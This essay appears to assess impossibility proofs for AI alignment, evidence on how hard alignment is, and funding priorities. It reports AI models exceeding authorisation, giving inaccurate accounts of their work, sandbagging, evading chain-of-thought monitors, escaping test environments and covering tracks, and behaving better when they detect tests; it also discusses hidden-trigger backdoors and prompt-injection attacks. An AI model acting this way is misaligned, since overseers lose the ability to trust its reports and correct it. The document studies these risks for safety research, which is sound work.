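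Some individual programs are safe but cannot be proved safe. Suppose the email assistant deletes the files if it ever finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that axioms this strong cannot prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, the assistant is safe, but nobody can prove it from those axioms. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Gödel's theorem to argue that some safe AI systems have no proof of safety. That is correct, but somebody had to design this assistant to have the problem, and nobody has shown that useful AI systems contain anything like it.

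The claim that no aligned system exists conflicts with the proof, because Rice's theorem applies only if at least one program has the property in question. If there were no aligned systems, a checker that always answered "misaligned" would be right every time. Melo and colleagues give only trivial examples of aligned programs, which stop immediately or print only approved statements. Whether a useful aligned system exists remains an open question, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that none does.

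The proofs also don't rule out building an aligned system. A builder needs to produce only one good program, ideally one that is easy to check, rather than judge every possible program. Programmers have proved, for example, that particular sorting programs put every possible list in order, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly.

The comparison with sorting makes today's AI look too easy to check, however. A language model is produced by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than written line by line, and it isn't designed to be checked. This makes it more like the theorem's arbitrary program than a sorting program is. But the proofs rely on programs written to defeat the checker, which ordinary training doesn't set out to produce. Researchers therefore have to study trained models to find out how hard they are to check.

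*The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five lines of proof and calls each "sufficient on its own to demonstrate the impossibility of alignment". A proof that safety is hard to verify cannot support that conclusion, even if, as the paper argues, the proof still holds when people tolerate a small rate of error.

### Containing a superintelligence

In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether people could contain a superintelligent machine. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people if the computation halts. Deciding whether this program harms people means deciding whether the computation halts.

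Their definition requires the strategy to allow every harmless action, so the proof doesn't rule out a strategy that sometimes stops the machine unnecessarily. If the machine were as dangerous as they suppose, its owners might accept many unnecessary stops, although a less scrupulous competitor might not.

They also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and that it has some operation that harms humans. An ordinary laptop can simulate any program that fits in its memory, and this doesn't make it dangerous. The danger depends on whether the machine would carry out the harmful operation when the simulated program finished. Alignment research aims to make sure that it wouldn't, so the proof assumes a machine on which that research has already failed. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing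 that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The theorems show that any given method of prediction fails on some programs, not that it fails on every powerful one.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that people could restrict themselves to programs they can check. They agree that engineers already do this for train scheduling, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. This may well be true, but it is an argument about which systems would be useful and is not part of the proof. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about confining AI, also notes that their result holds "only for arbitrary programs".

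*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) is the most useful guide to these results because it records which ones have been proved. It lists uncontainability and unverifiability as proved, both as consequences of Rice's theorem. It lists the claim that people could not switch off an intelligent agent as proved only under limited assumptions. The proof that humans cannot control a superior intelligence holds only under what the survey calls degenerate conditions. It relies on giving a self-contradictory order to a system that takes every order literally. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same argument would show that people cannot control one another, or themselves. They conclude that Rice-type results rule out 100% guarantees of safety.

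### Systems that change themselves

Most proofs concern a fixed program, but a system that does AI research might rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm could tell in advance if a safe system would still be safe after its next modification. Staying safe after the modification is a property of the original program's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

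He draws a much stronger conclusion from this, that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing, but it doesn't follow. Suppose 100 is the only unsafe output, and each modification raises a program's output by one. The theorem covers this rule, because the rule turns a safe program that outputs 99 into an unsafe one. But a program that starts at 101 will never output 100, because its output only rises. We can therefore prove that this program will stay safe even though it changes forever, and even though no method works for every starting program.

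Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first. To understand a general system, the supervisor would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a good objection to relying on an AI supervisor's unaided judgement. The objection is weaker if the supervised system must supply a proof that each change is safe, because a short, simple program can check a proof far too difficult for it to find. He discusses this arrangement and notes that it would prevent the system from making safe changes whose proofs were too complex. He also says that his results don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

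### Finite machines and the cost of checking them

Real computers have finite memories, so strictly speaking Turing's theorem doesn't apply to them. In principle, an examiner could try every input. Melo and colleagues show that this would determine whether a network is aligned, provided the network always finishes and reads inputs of a fixed length. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. A message of 40 characters takes up 320 bits, which gives about 10^96 cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

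Both conditions are necessary. The email assistant in the reduction always finishes its reply, but its alignment is still undecidable because the number of messages is unlimited. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model that stops after a fixed number of words may be checkable in principle, but a developer who runs it in an open-ended loop has built an agent that might never stop. They suggest a counter that forces the agent to halt, but state that halting only makes alignment checkable and doesn't ensure it.

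Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite machine does not help with checking another. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide this for any single machine, so the objection again concerns universal checkers. The practical difficulty with a single machine is how long the search would take.

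In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that the undecidability result doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. The relevant result is that verification is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also solve thousands of others, such as planning the shortest delivery route, for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

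The reason is clearest in the kind of network Agarwal considers. Each unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Inputs that give the same units positive totals form a region, and within each region the network's output is a linear function of its input. An exact checker can therefore go through the regions one at a time, but their number can grow very rapidly as the network gets deeper and takes in more inputs.

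Agarwal derives a trilemma in which a checker can have any two of three properties, but not all three. The properties are soundness (it never approves a misaligned system), completeness (it never rejects an aligned one) and speed. To demonstrate this, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A fast, sound method certified this for up to 49% of the square, but not for all of it.

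This experiment is little evidence either way about the trilemma. Each of the 32 units switches on along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 regions. Since the output is linear in each region, an exact checker would only have to test the regions' corners, which takes a fraction of a second. The fast method failed because its estimates are rough. The property may also be false in places, since the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points. NP-hardness describes the worst case among large networks, and a given network may be much easier to check. Großmann (2026) concedes the same about all the worst-case results he collects in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, although he argues more broadly that alignment is the wrong goal.

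### What tests can and cannot rule out

Agarwal's other barrier is that however many inputs an examiner tests, a different system could give the same answers to all of them and misbehave on an untested input. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that output 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 for the rest, and calls a system aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on numbers between the two thresholds, so an examiner who never tests one of those numbers cannot tell the systems apart.

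The example is weaker than it looks, because an examiner who knows the standard can try 0.05, for which the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. A hidden password would illustrate the problem better. Suppose a model behaves well unless a message contains one particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 such strings, so no realistic amount of testing would find the right one.

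Agarwal's proof also assumes that the examiner sees only the system's answers. Someone who can look inside one of the threshold systems can read the threshold directly. The method in the experiment also reads the network's weights, and it covers infinitely many inputs at once. The testing barrier is therefore a good argument for research on what goes on inside models.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another argument for the same research. Behaviour can confirm a hypothesis about a model's alignment only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same observations. If a model is honest only when it can tell that it is being tested, and it recognises every test, further tests will never distinguish it from a model that is always honest.

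Testing can still put a statistical upper bound on how often a system fails. If an examiner draws n inputs at random and sees no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million tests without a failure would therefore support a rate below one in a million, but only if the inputs in real use resemble the ones tested, and an attacker will deliberately choose inputs that don't.

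Großmann cites a 2023 result by Wolf and colleagues, who show that, in their framework, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model has some chance of showing. The framework treats a trained model as a blend of well-behaved and badly behaved components. Suppose the badly behaved component has a weight of one in a million. The prompt shifts the weights, because the model continues in the style of whichever component best fits the text so far. If each sentence of the prompt is four times as likely to come from the badly behaved component as from the well-behaved one, ten sentences bring the odds to about even, since 4^10 is roughly a million. If training makes the badly behaved component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only five more sentences.

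Training usually can't reduce the weight to zero, because a language model gives every sequence of words a nonzero probability. This result concerns the models themselves rather than the people checking them, so it is closer than Rice's theorem to a limit on what developers can build. But it assumes an adversary who can write prompts of any length and a model with no surrounding safeguards. A developer can limit prompt length or add a filter that blocks bad outputs entirely.

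Filters also have limits. Großmann cites a 2026 paper by Ball and colleagues, who construct models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and identify settings in which filtering the outputs is also infeasible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies training that leaves every output possible, combined with filters that have limited computing power. These papers show that such a combination can fail, but a developer still has to find out whether it fails for the model and filter in use.

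### Building the guarantee into the design

The published version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers should stop trying to certify arbitrary models and should instead build systems whose design guarantees the property they want. For example, training alone doesn't keep a classifier's estimate of the probability that a picture shows a cat between 0 and 1. Adding a final step that limits the output to that range guarantees this for every possible picture, without anyone needing to understand the rest of the network.

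The same idea can be applied to alignment by having a second program check each output before release and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. As long as the model and the checker always finish running, every released output passes the check. Melo and colleagues also want developers to start from components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out either method, because neither requires the developer to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

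Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a more ambitious version. As Großmann describes it, the approach has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. For the controller of a chemical plant, the world model might be a set of equations for temperature and pressure. The specification might be that the pressure stays below a limit, and the guarantee might be that the chance of exceeding it is under one in a million per year. The verifier may reject any controller it cannot prove safe, and the developer then has to design another.

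The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. Engineers understand chemical plants well enough to write both. For an assistant that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict what those people do with the advice, and the specification would have to define harm. Melo and colleagues say that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty of their design. A judge that examines outputs one at a time could also approve each step of an agent's plan but miss the harm the steps cause together.

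Some facts a world model needs may not exist yet. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen appears that depends on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge becomes useful for making a weapon. A safety proof completed before the pathogen appeared would have failed to protect anyone, even though it contained no error.

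Even a narrow technical premise can fail where people most need it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested a certificate about how sensitive a model's numerical representation of a text is to small edits. The certificate is valid whenever a certain inequality holds, which it did for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, the kind an attacker would choose. These figures come from a single pair of tests on one dataset and concern a much more modest property than alignment.

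A narrow system in a well-understood setting can still have a strong guarantee by design, and better world models would widen the range of such settings. This approach cannot yet provide general alignment, because nobody has an adequate world model or specification for open-ended use. That gap exists because people don't know enough about the world and their own wishes, and no theorem shows that it is permanent.

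### What follows for funding

The proofs show that no tool can certify every possible AI system quickly and without error, so a funder should turn down any proposal to build one. Rejecting these proposals would save little money, since few alignment researchers seem to be trying to build such a tool.

Justifying cuts to alignment research as a whole would require a proof that every system capable enough to be useful must also be misaligned, and none of these papers contains one. In the previous section's spending model, the proofs reduce the mitigable share φ to zero for universal certification but leave it unchanged for other alignment research. They rule out only perfect guarantees, while the benefits in that model come from making a catastrophe less likely. A method that cut the risk from 1% to 0.67% would be worth just as much even if nobody could ever prove the risk to be zero.

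The results are a reason to fund some kinds of alignment work over others. More tests of the same kind bring diminishing returns, because they cannot find a rare trigger or expose a model that recognises when it is being tested. Methods for reading a model's internal workings don't face that barrier. Research on architectures that are easier to verify could avoid the worst cases behind the NP-hardness results, and research on world models and specifications addresses the weak point of Guaranteed Safe AI. A funder assessing a proposed verification method can ask whether it has to work on any system or only on systems designed for it.

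## How hard alignment is in practice

The impossibility proofs do not show how hard it is to align the systems that companies build, and the value of further research depends on that difficulty. If alignment is easy, developers will achieve it with the work they already do, and extra research will add little. It will also add little if alignment is impossible, because nothing it produces will work. Extra research is most valuable if alignment is possible but takes a lot of effort.

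Suppose, as a made-up example, that a grant removes a tenth of the risk that research can remove. If alignment is easy, the risk might be 0.1%, all of it removable, and the grant lowers it by 0.01 percentage points. If alignment is hard but feasible, the risk might be 10%, half of it removable, and the grant lowers it by 0.5 percentage points. If alignment is infeasible, the risk might be 50%, and the grant doesn't lower it.

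This way of thinking about difficulty goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are. Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario. This view suited Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to study its safety, but the reasoning holds regardless of who offers it.

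Anthropic added that alignment research can be useful even if alignment is infeasible, because repeated failures of different techniques would give governments evidence to act on. It also noted that a world where alignment is infeasible might look like one where it is easy until somebody builds a very powerful system, so good behaviour in today's models is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The case that alignment is easy

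In 2019, prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The dominant training method was then trial and error in simulated worlds. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about people. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing, so they pick up a great deal about what people value before any alignment training begins. A developer can now write that a model should be helpful and avoid harm, and the model will have a good idea of what those words mean. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, thinks current strategies will be enough.

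Learning from human text solves the old problem of explaining human values to a machine, but developers still have to get the machine to adopt them. A model can understand what people value without acting on it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

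Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can fail and try again. He expects them to learn from failures and improve, as engineers do when a bridge falls, because progress has been smooth and a new model costs too much to build and run to suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Each aligned model can help people supervise the next, which will be only slightly more capable. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of this kind had worked better than he expected.

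Some estimates of the risk have fallen a long way. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, one of the researchers behind Guaranteed Safe AI, cut his probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. This is a big change of mind, but it doesn't obviously justify a smaller budget. If research could remove half of a 5% risk, the removable part would be 2.5%, about twice the level at which spending becomes worthwhile in the corrected version of Jones's model. (The comparison is rough, since Dalrymple's estimate isn't limited to the next ten years.)

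Garriga-Alonso doesn't recommend stopping either. In a public exchange with Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, he wrote that everyone would be in terrible shape if all alignment researchers quit. He claims that Anthropic and others already do enough, so additional people should work on something else. This argument against expanding the field depends on the problem staying about as hard as it is now.

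### Why the hard part may still be ahead

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger agrees that present models are fairly well aligned and that present investment is working, but explains why he is still very worried. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is a steam-engine problem, and he expects them to solve it. But he thinks it could easily be an Apollo problem, because the reasons people originally gave for expecting difficulty have mostly not been tested.

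One reason to expect alignment to get harder is that people will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Today a person can read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Once a model's work is too complex for anyone to follow, developers lose the reliable feedback they now use to correct it. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told the publication Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

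The other reason is that a model may behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then behave badly in situations nobody can check. Hubinger describes three ways this could come about and gives a probability that each turns out to be catastrophic:

| How the misalignment arises | Estimate in early 2024 | Estimate in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
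| Later training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | no new figure |
| Training on long real-world tasks produces a misaligned agent | 20–25% | no new figure, still his main worry |

If the older figures still hold and the three are independent, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic is between 29% and 39%.

The second route to misalignment starts from a language model's ability to imitate many kinds of character. When models resort to blackmail in tests, Hubinger thinks they are mostly imitating fictional AIs, which makes the misbehaviour easy to spot. Training for greater ability will favour more capable characters, and a capable misaligned character would be better at hiding its misalignment. Garriga-Alonso replies that no misaligned superintelligence has ever written anything for a model to imitate, so producing one would take very strong training pressure. Hubinger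 expects companies to apply that much pressure.

For the third route, suppose a company trains an AI to run a business and rewards it for the money the business has made after a year. Holding on to resources, gaining influence and staying switched on all help to make money, so training rewards them directly. A system that plans this far ahead may also develop lasting goals of its own. Whatever those goals are, it then has a reason to behave well in training, because training won't change them if its behaviour already earns full reward. Hubinger wrote in late 2025 that companies did little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

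He also disputes the claim that developers can fail without disaster. A misaligned model too weak to take over the world could still be dangerous if its developer uses it to help build its successor. It could covertly sabotage safety research, for example by reversing the sign of some experimental results, and make the successor pursue the older model's goals, and developers would then see no visible failure to learn from.

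Hubinger adds that the gap between one model and the next will widen because capability grows exponentially. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that whether growth is exponential depends on how capability is measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles at regular intervals, but an index based on their benchmark scores rises in roughly a straight line. Neither measures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next, so this part of the disagreement is unresolved.

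### Possible in principle, but not in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about alignment, doesn't claim that it is impossible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they have to find those ideas by trial and error, and he expects the first failure with a sufficiently capable system to kill everyone. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks present methods are not on course for even that.

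Yudkowsky's argument requires that lessons from weaker systems mostly won't carry over to dangerous ones. He says many problems will not appear naturally until a system is capable enough to be dangerous. Researchers have partly got around this by deliberately training misaligned models, called "model organisms" after the animals used in biology research, and testing remedies on them. Yudkowsky accepts that this can help but doubts that anyone can anticipate all the important problems and reproduce them accurately enough. So far, researchers have reproduced or come across several of the problems that he and others predicted, including models that pretend to be aligned, but nobody can yet tell how many they have missed.

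If Yudkowsky is right, the difficulty of alignment depends partly on how much time and how many attempts people have. The same research programme could be hopeless over three years and promising over thirty, so slowing AI development could raise the value of alignment research.

### What tests of recent models have found

In September 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train covert behaviour out of two OpenAI models. They taught the models written rules against covert action and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. Covert actions became far rarer, even in kinds of test not used in training, but they did not stop. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the experimenters found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in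 real use.

Newer evidence comes mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about the testing of a new model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress on ordinary work, since the tasks came from real use.

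But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors detecting it. Because the testers had told it to do these things, the results don't show that it would choose to do them. Hubinger was optimistic about current models partly because they reasoned so openly about misbehaving, though, and that advantage is shrinking. According to Transformer, OpenAI concedes in its system card that it would probably not notice if Astra covertly underperformed.

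OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking first. It was also more capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off in which the model was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", but also continued when it should have asked permission.

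OpenAI, a leading AI company, trained GPT-6.1 Astra to be more capable and more persistent than the model before it, and the new model was less aligned, which is strong evidence against alignment by default. The regression also looks like a mild form of what Hubinger expects from training on long tasks, although OpenAI has not yet established the cause. However, tests caught the problem and OpenAI cancelled the launch because of it, as should happen if Garriga-Alonso is right about learning from failure. OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and reward the correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If that works, it will be another case of successfully fixing a visible problem, but the training could also teach the model to give accounts that only look honest to whoever grades them.

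Anthropic's assessments of misalignment risk have become slightly less reassuring. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low" three weeks later. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models, with minimal real-world effect, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

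Anthropic's "low" risk rating is the conclusion of a long argument, not a measured rate. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better at covert action than earlier models. Anthropic accepted that this weakened parts of the argument but said the remaining evidence was enough to keep the rating at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but he worries that because Anthropic assesses only what has changed since the last model, it could keep relying on the argument after it is no longer credible.

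### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these results come from tests, and recent models can often detect that they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) gives a figure of 29% for Claude Mythos Preview, from April.

How much this matters depends on how many tests the model recognises. Take the worst case, in which a misaligned model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and assume that the tests it doesn't recognise resemble real use. Then only the unrecognised tests are informative. As the previous section explained, n random tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n. If the model recognises a share s of the tests, the limit rises to 3/((1 − s)n). For three million tests without a failure, this gives:

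| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative tests | Failure rate the tests can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000,000 | above 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 41.1% | 1,767,000 | above 1 in 589,000 |
| 99% | 30,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 300 | above 1 in 100 |
| All | 0 | none |

If Astra recognised only 41.1% of the tests, the effect would be small, because the limit would less than double. The true share may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without its output showing it. A model is also more likely to recognise an elaborate scenario designed to elicit seriously harmful behaviour than an ordinary coding task, so it may recognise nearly all of the tests that matter most even if the average across all tests is moderate.

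Researchers can measure how a model's sense of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal activity that corresponds to it. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The tests had therefore made the model look only somewhat better than it was. This is limited reassurance, because the method may not suppress all of the awareness and later models are better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

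### Why rare failures still matter

A model that rarely fails can still fail many times if it is widely used, so even an accurate failure rate doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough. Rathod reports that Mythos Preview escaped its test environment and covered its tracks in under 0.001% of cases. If that were also the rate in ordinary use, a billion uses could produce up to 10,000 such escapes.

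A thousand failures are tolerable only if the worst of them is. If each one deletes files worth $100, the total cost is $100,000, which is trivial for a product with a billion uses. But even one failure is too many if it could cause a catastrophe. With a failure rate of p, the chance of at least one failure in n independent uses is about 1 − exp(−np). To keep this below 1% over a billion uses, p has to be below about one in 100 billion. Confirming such a rate by testing alone would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, even if the model never recognised that it was being tested. For the worst failures, developers therefore need either other evidence, such as an understanding of the model's internal workings, or safeguards that make a single failure survivable.

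Attackers make rare failures more common by searching for them. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages and other outside material, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, but about one attack in 480 still succeeded. If attempts succeed independently, someone who can try 330 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

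Total harm can also grow while the failure rate falls. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but people use it three times as much, the number of failures rises by half, and a more capable model can do more damage with each failure. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date by a significant margin and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

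Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, believes that aligned AI is possible but thinks present systems are nowhere near safe enough. In December 2025 he said that companies would have to make them "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from things like nuclear reactors. His standard is for deciding whether to build a system, and alignment research can be worth its cost long before any system meets it.

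### Which part of the range the evidence favours

Alignment doesn't seem to come by default. GPT-6.1 Astra became less aligned as it became more capable, and both leading companies still find serious failures after years of specialised work. They also act as though more work is needed. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. OpenAI has written that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Companies may exaggerate dangers that make their products sound powerful, but delays and cancelled launches cost them money.

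For present systems, there is also strong evidence against alignment being infeasible. Training reduces misaligned behaviour, sometimes by a lot, and some of the improvement carries over to situations the training didn't cover. Aligning today's models is therefore of intermediate difficulty, probably towards the easier side.

For systems more capable than people, the evidence is much weaker. Under either Hubinger's Apollo-sized problem or Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, developers would see roughly what they see now: well-behaved models whose remaining failures people can mostly detect. Fixing more visible failures will therefore do little to show which scenario is true. Researchers would learn more from experiments in which some of them hide misalignment in a model and others try to find and remove it, or from training model organisms on long tasks and seeing what goals they develop.

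A funder doesn't need to know where superhuman systems fall on the range. The corrected version of Jones's model implies that spending on a 10% risk is worthwhile if research has at least a 24% chance of working, which here is the chance that alignment falls in the intermediate range. At a 20% risk, the required chance is 12%. The evidence on current models makes it hard to justify an estimate below either figure, although both figures depend on Jones's guess about how effective spending is. Greenblatt's judgement also supports spending, because he thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

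The case for outside funding is weaker when the money goes to fixing failures users can see, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own work, because OpenAI has to fix those anyway if it wants to sell a successor.

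## What to fund if alignment cannot be achieved

Researchers might fail to align very capable AI systems because alignment is impossible, or because it takes longer than companies need to build something dangerous. If researchers only lack time, funders can help by paying for measures that slow AI development. If alignment is impossible, more time doesn't help, and people would have to leave the dangerous systems unbuilt permanently.

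### The argument for doing something else

In 2022 some of the gloomiest assessments of alignment came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a forum post from that year, questions MIRI's strategy. It describes a hypothetical person who thinks AI safety is the biggest problem in the world and knows of several very different approaches to it. This person is at least 99% sure that the approach they know best will fail, yet recommends that everyone keep working on that one.

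The post lists four approaches with an outside chance of preventing disaster. People could solve technical alignment, look for a simple specification of what is valuable, persuade much of the field to work on safety instead of capability, or get countries to agree to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one. The author doesn't claim any of these is likely to work, only that the other three deserve the effort if alignment's chance of success is low enough. MIRI's staff might still be better at alignment than at anything else, but they could have told everyone else to try something different.

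Some readers replied that MIRI had probably considered the alternatives and found them equally hopeless. They pointed out that the world has failed to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, and argued that banning AI research should be much harder. The author answered that people worried about AI had put very little effort into a gain-of-function ban, so the lack of one was weak evidence about what a serious campaign could achieve. Banning gain-of-function research first, as one critic had proposed, might also take eight years, which would be too long.

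The gain-of-function comparison is a good reason to think a ban on AI research is unlikely. But it doesn't show that a ban is less likely than solving alignment, and a funder choosing between them needs to know which is more likely.

Another reader pointed out that the best strategy if alignment is hard conflicts with the best strategy if it is easy. If alignment is hard and AI improves very fast, the world may need something like a global police force to shut down AI research. If alignment is fairly easy, it is better to steer research towards safer kinds of progress, which a shutdown would prevent. Since experts disagree about how hard alignment is, a funder who switches to supporting a shutdown too early could do harm.

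### How MIRI changed course

MIRI has changed its mind before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided this was wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment. In 2020 Soares wrote that a research programme begun three years earlier had "largely failed".

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communication would generally come before research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous projects later.

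MIRI gave two reasons: it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. The 2022 post had called for this comparison, and the answer changed partly because policy work had started to look more promising.

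*The Problem* explains why MIRI doesn't expect more money to rescue alignment research. The leaders of a well-funded crash programme would have to find the few experts who can tell a safe proposal from a fatal one, among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. The leaders would also have to be willing to reject every proposal at first. MIRI thinks there are too few such experts, and that the research could take several generations of researchers.

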